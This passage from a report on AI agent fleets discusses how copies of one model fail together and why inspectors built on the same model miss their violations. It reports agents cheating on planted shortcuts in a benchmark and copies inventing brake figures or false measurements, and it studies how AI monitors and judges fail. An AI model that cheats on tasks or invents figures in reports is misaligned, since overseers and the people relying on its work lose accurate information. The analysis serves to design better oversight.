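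The choice of model still makes a large difference. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, cheating rates ranged from about 21% to 76% across models and from about 16% to 83% across types of task. None of the three studies followed a working fleet from day to day, so we still don't know how strongly different models' daily failure rates are correlated.

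### Inspectors built on the same model

An AI inspector that runs on the same model as the copies may miss the violations they tend to commit, because it learned what an acceptable report looks like from the same training. If that training left the model inclined to treat a plausible estimate as good enough, the inspector may approve an invented brake figure for the same reason the copy entered it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that agents with the same model tend to share blind spots and are therefore less able to correct one another.

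Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from earlier work on software failures. Let b be the probability that a copy breaks the rule in a given situation, and t the probability that the inspector misses the violation. Averaged over all situations, the probability of an undetected violation is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

Suppose copies always break the rule in 10% of situations and never in the rest, and the inspector's miss rate averages 10% across situations. If it misses 10% in every situation, 1% of situations will end in an undetected violation. If it misses everything in the situations where copies break the rule and nothing elsewhere, its average miss rate is still 10%, but it catches no violations, and 10% of situations will end in an undetected one.

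An official can check for this by comparing how often the inspector misses the copies' violations with how often it misses violations planted by someone else. An inspector that misses 40% of the copies' violations and 10% of the planted ones is four times as likely to miss the copies' violations. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement after every update, and regards different vendors as only weak evidence of independence.

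*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another developer was no better than Claude at checking Claude's work.

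Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. A panel of judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, so together they were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. The last four added only about 0.2 of a vote.

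Conventional software can provide a more independent check. A short program could reject every brake figure that has no matching entry in the database, including any that a copy invents while the database is down. It does not judge plausibility, so it would not repeat the model's errors about which estimates are acceptable. But it would miss false cable measurements unless someone had programmed it to check those too. A human inspector can catch a wider range of problems but, as Ghanem points out, should form an opinion before seeing the AI's verdict, or the two may make the same mistakes.

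### What variety costs

A company that splits its work evenly among ten models gives 90% of it to models other than the best one. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers, unless the system had a good way of choosing a model for each question. Weaker models may also break the rule more often. If the best model breaks it in 10% of triggered cases and the other nine do so in 20%, splitting 100 triggered cases a day evenly among them raises the average from 10 violations a day to 19.

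Every model also needs its own tests, so the 600 clean runs that a retest of one model required become 6,000 for ten.

Correction can also be slower, because a condition that affects ten models requires ten corrections. If each developer has an 80% chance of finishing within a week, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. But when only one model fails, the company can move that model's work to the other nine while it waits, which a company with a single model cannot do.

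Genuinely different models may be hard to find, since three developers supply most of those in use and many models learn from overlapping data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that shared data can limit variety however many models a developer trains on it. If a rare type of lift is missing from the data, every model may make the same mistake about it. A data set large enough to contain one example on average still has about a 37% chance of containing none. Lowering that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as much. This is a worst case, but it suggests that reducing shared failures can require new data as well as new models.

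Each additional model also helps much less than the one before. At a correlation of 0.4, three models count as about 1.7 independent ones, ten count as 2.2, and no number of models counts as more than 2.5. Many companies would probably do best with two or three models that tests have shown to fail under different conditions. With three, a typical failure would still send roughly 330 cases to an office that can handle 50, so the company would also have to limit how many copies of each model one condition can reach.
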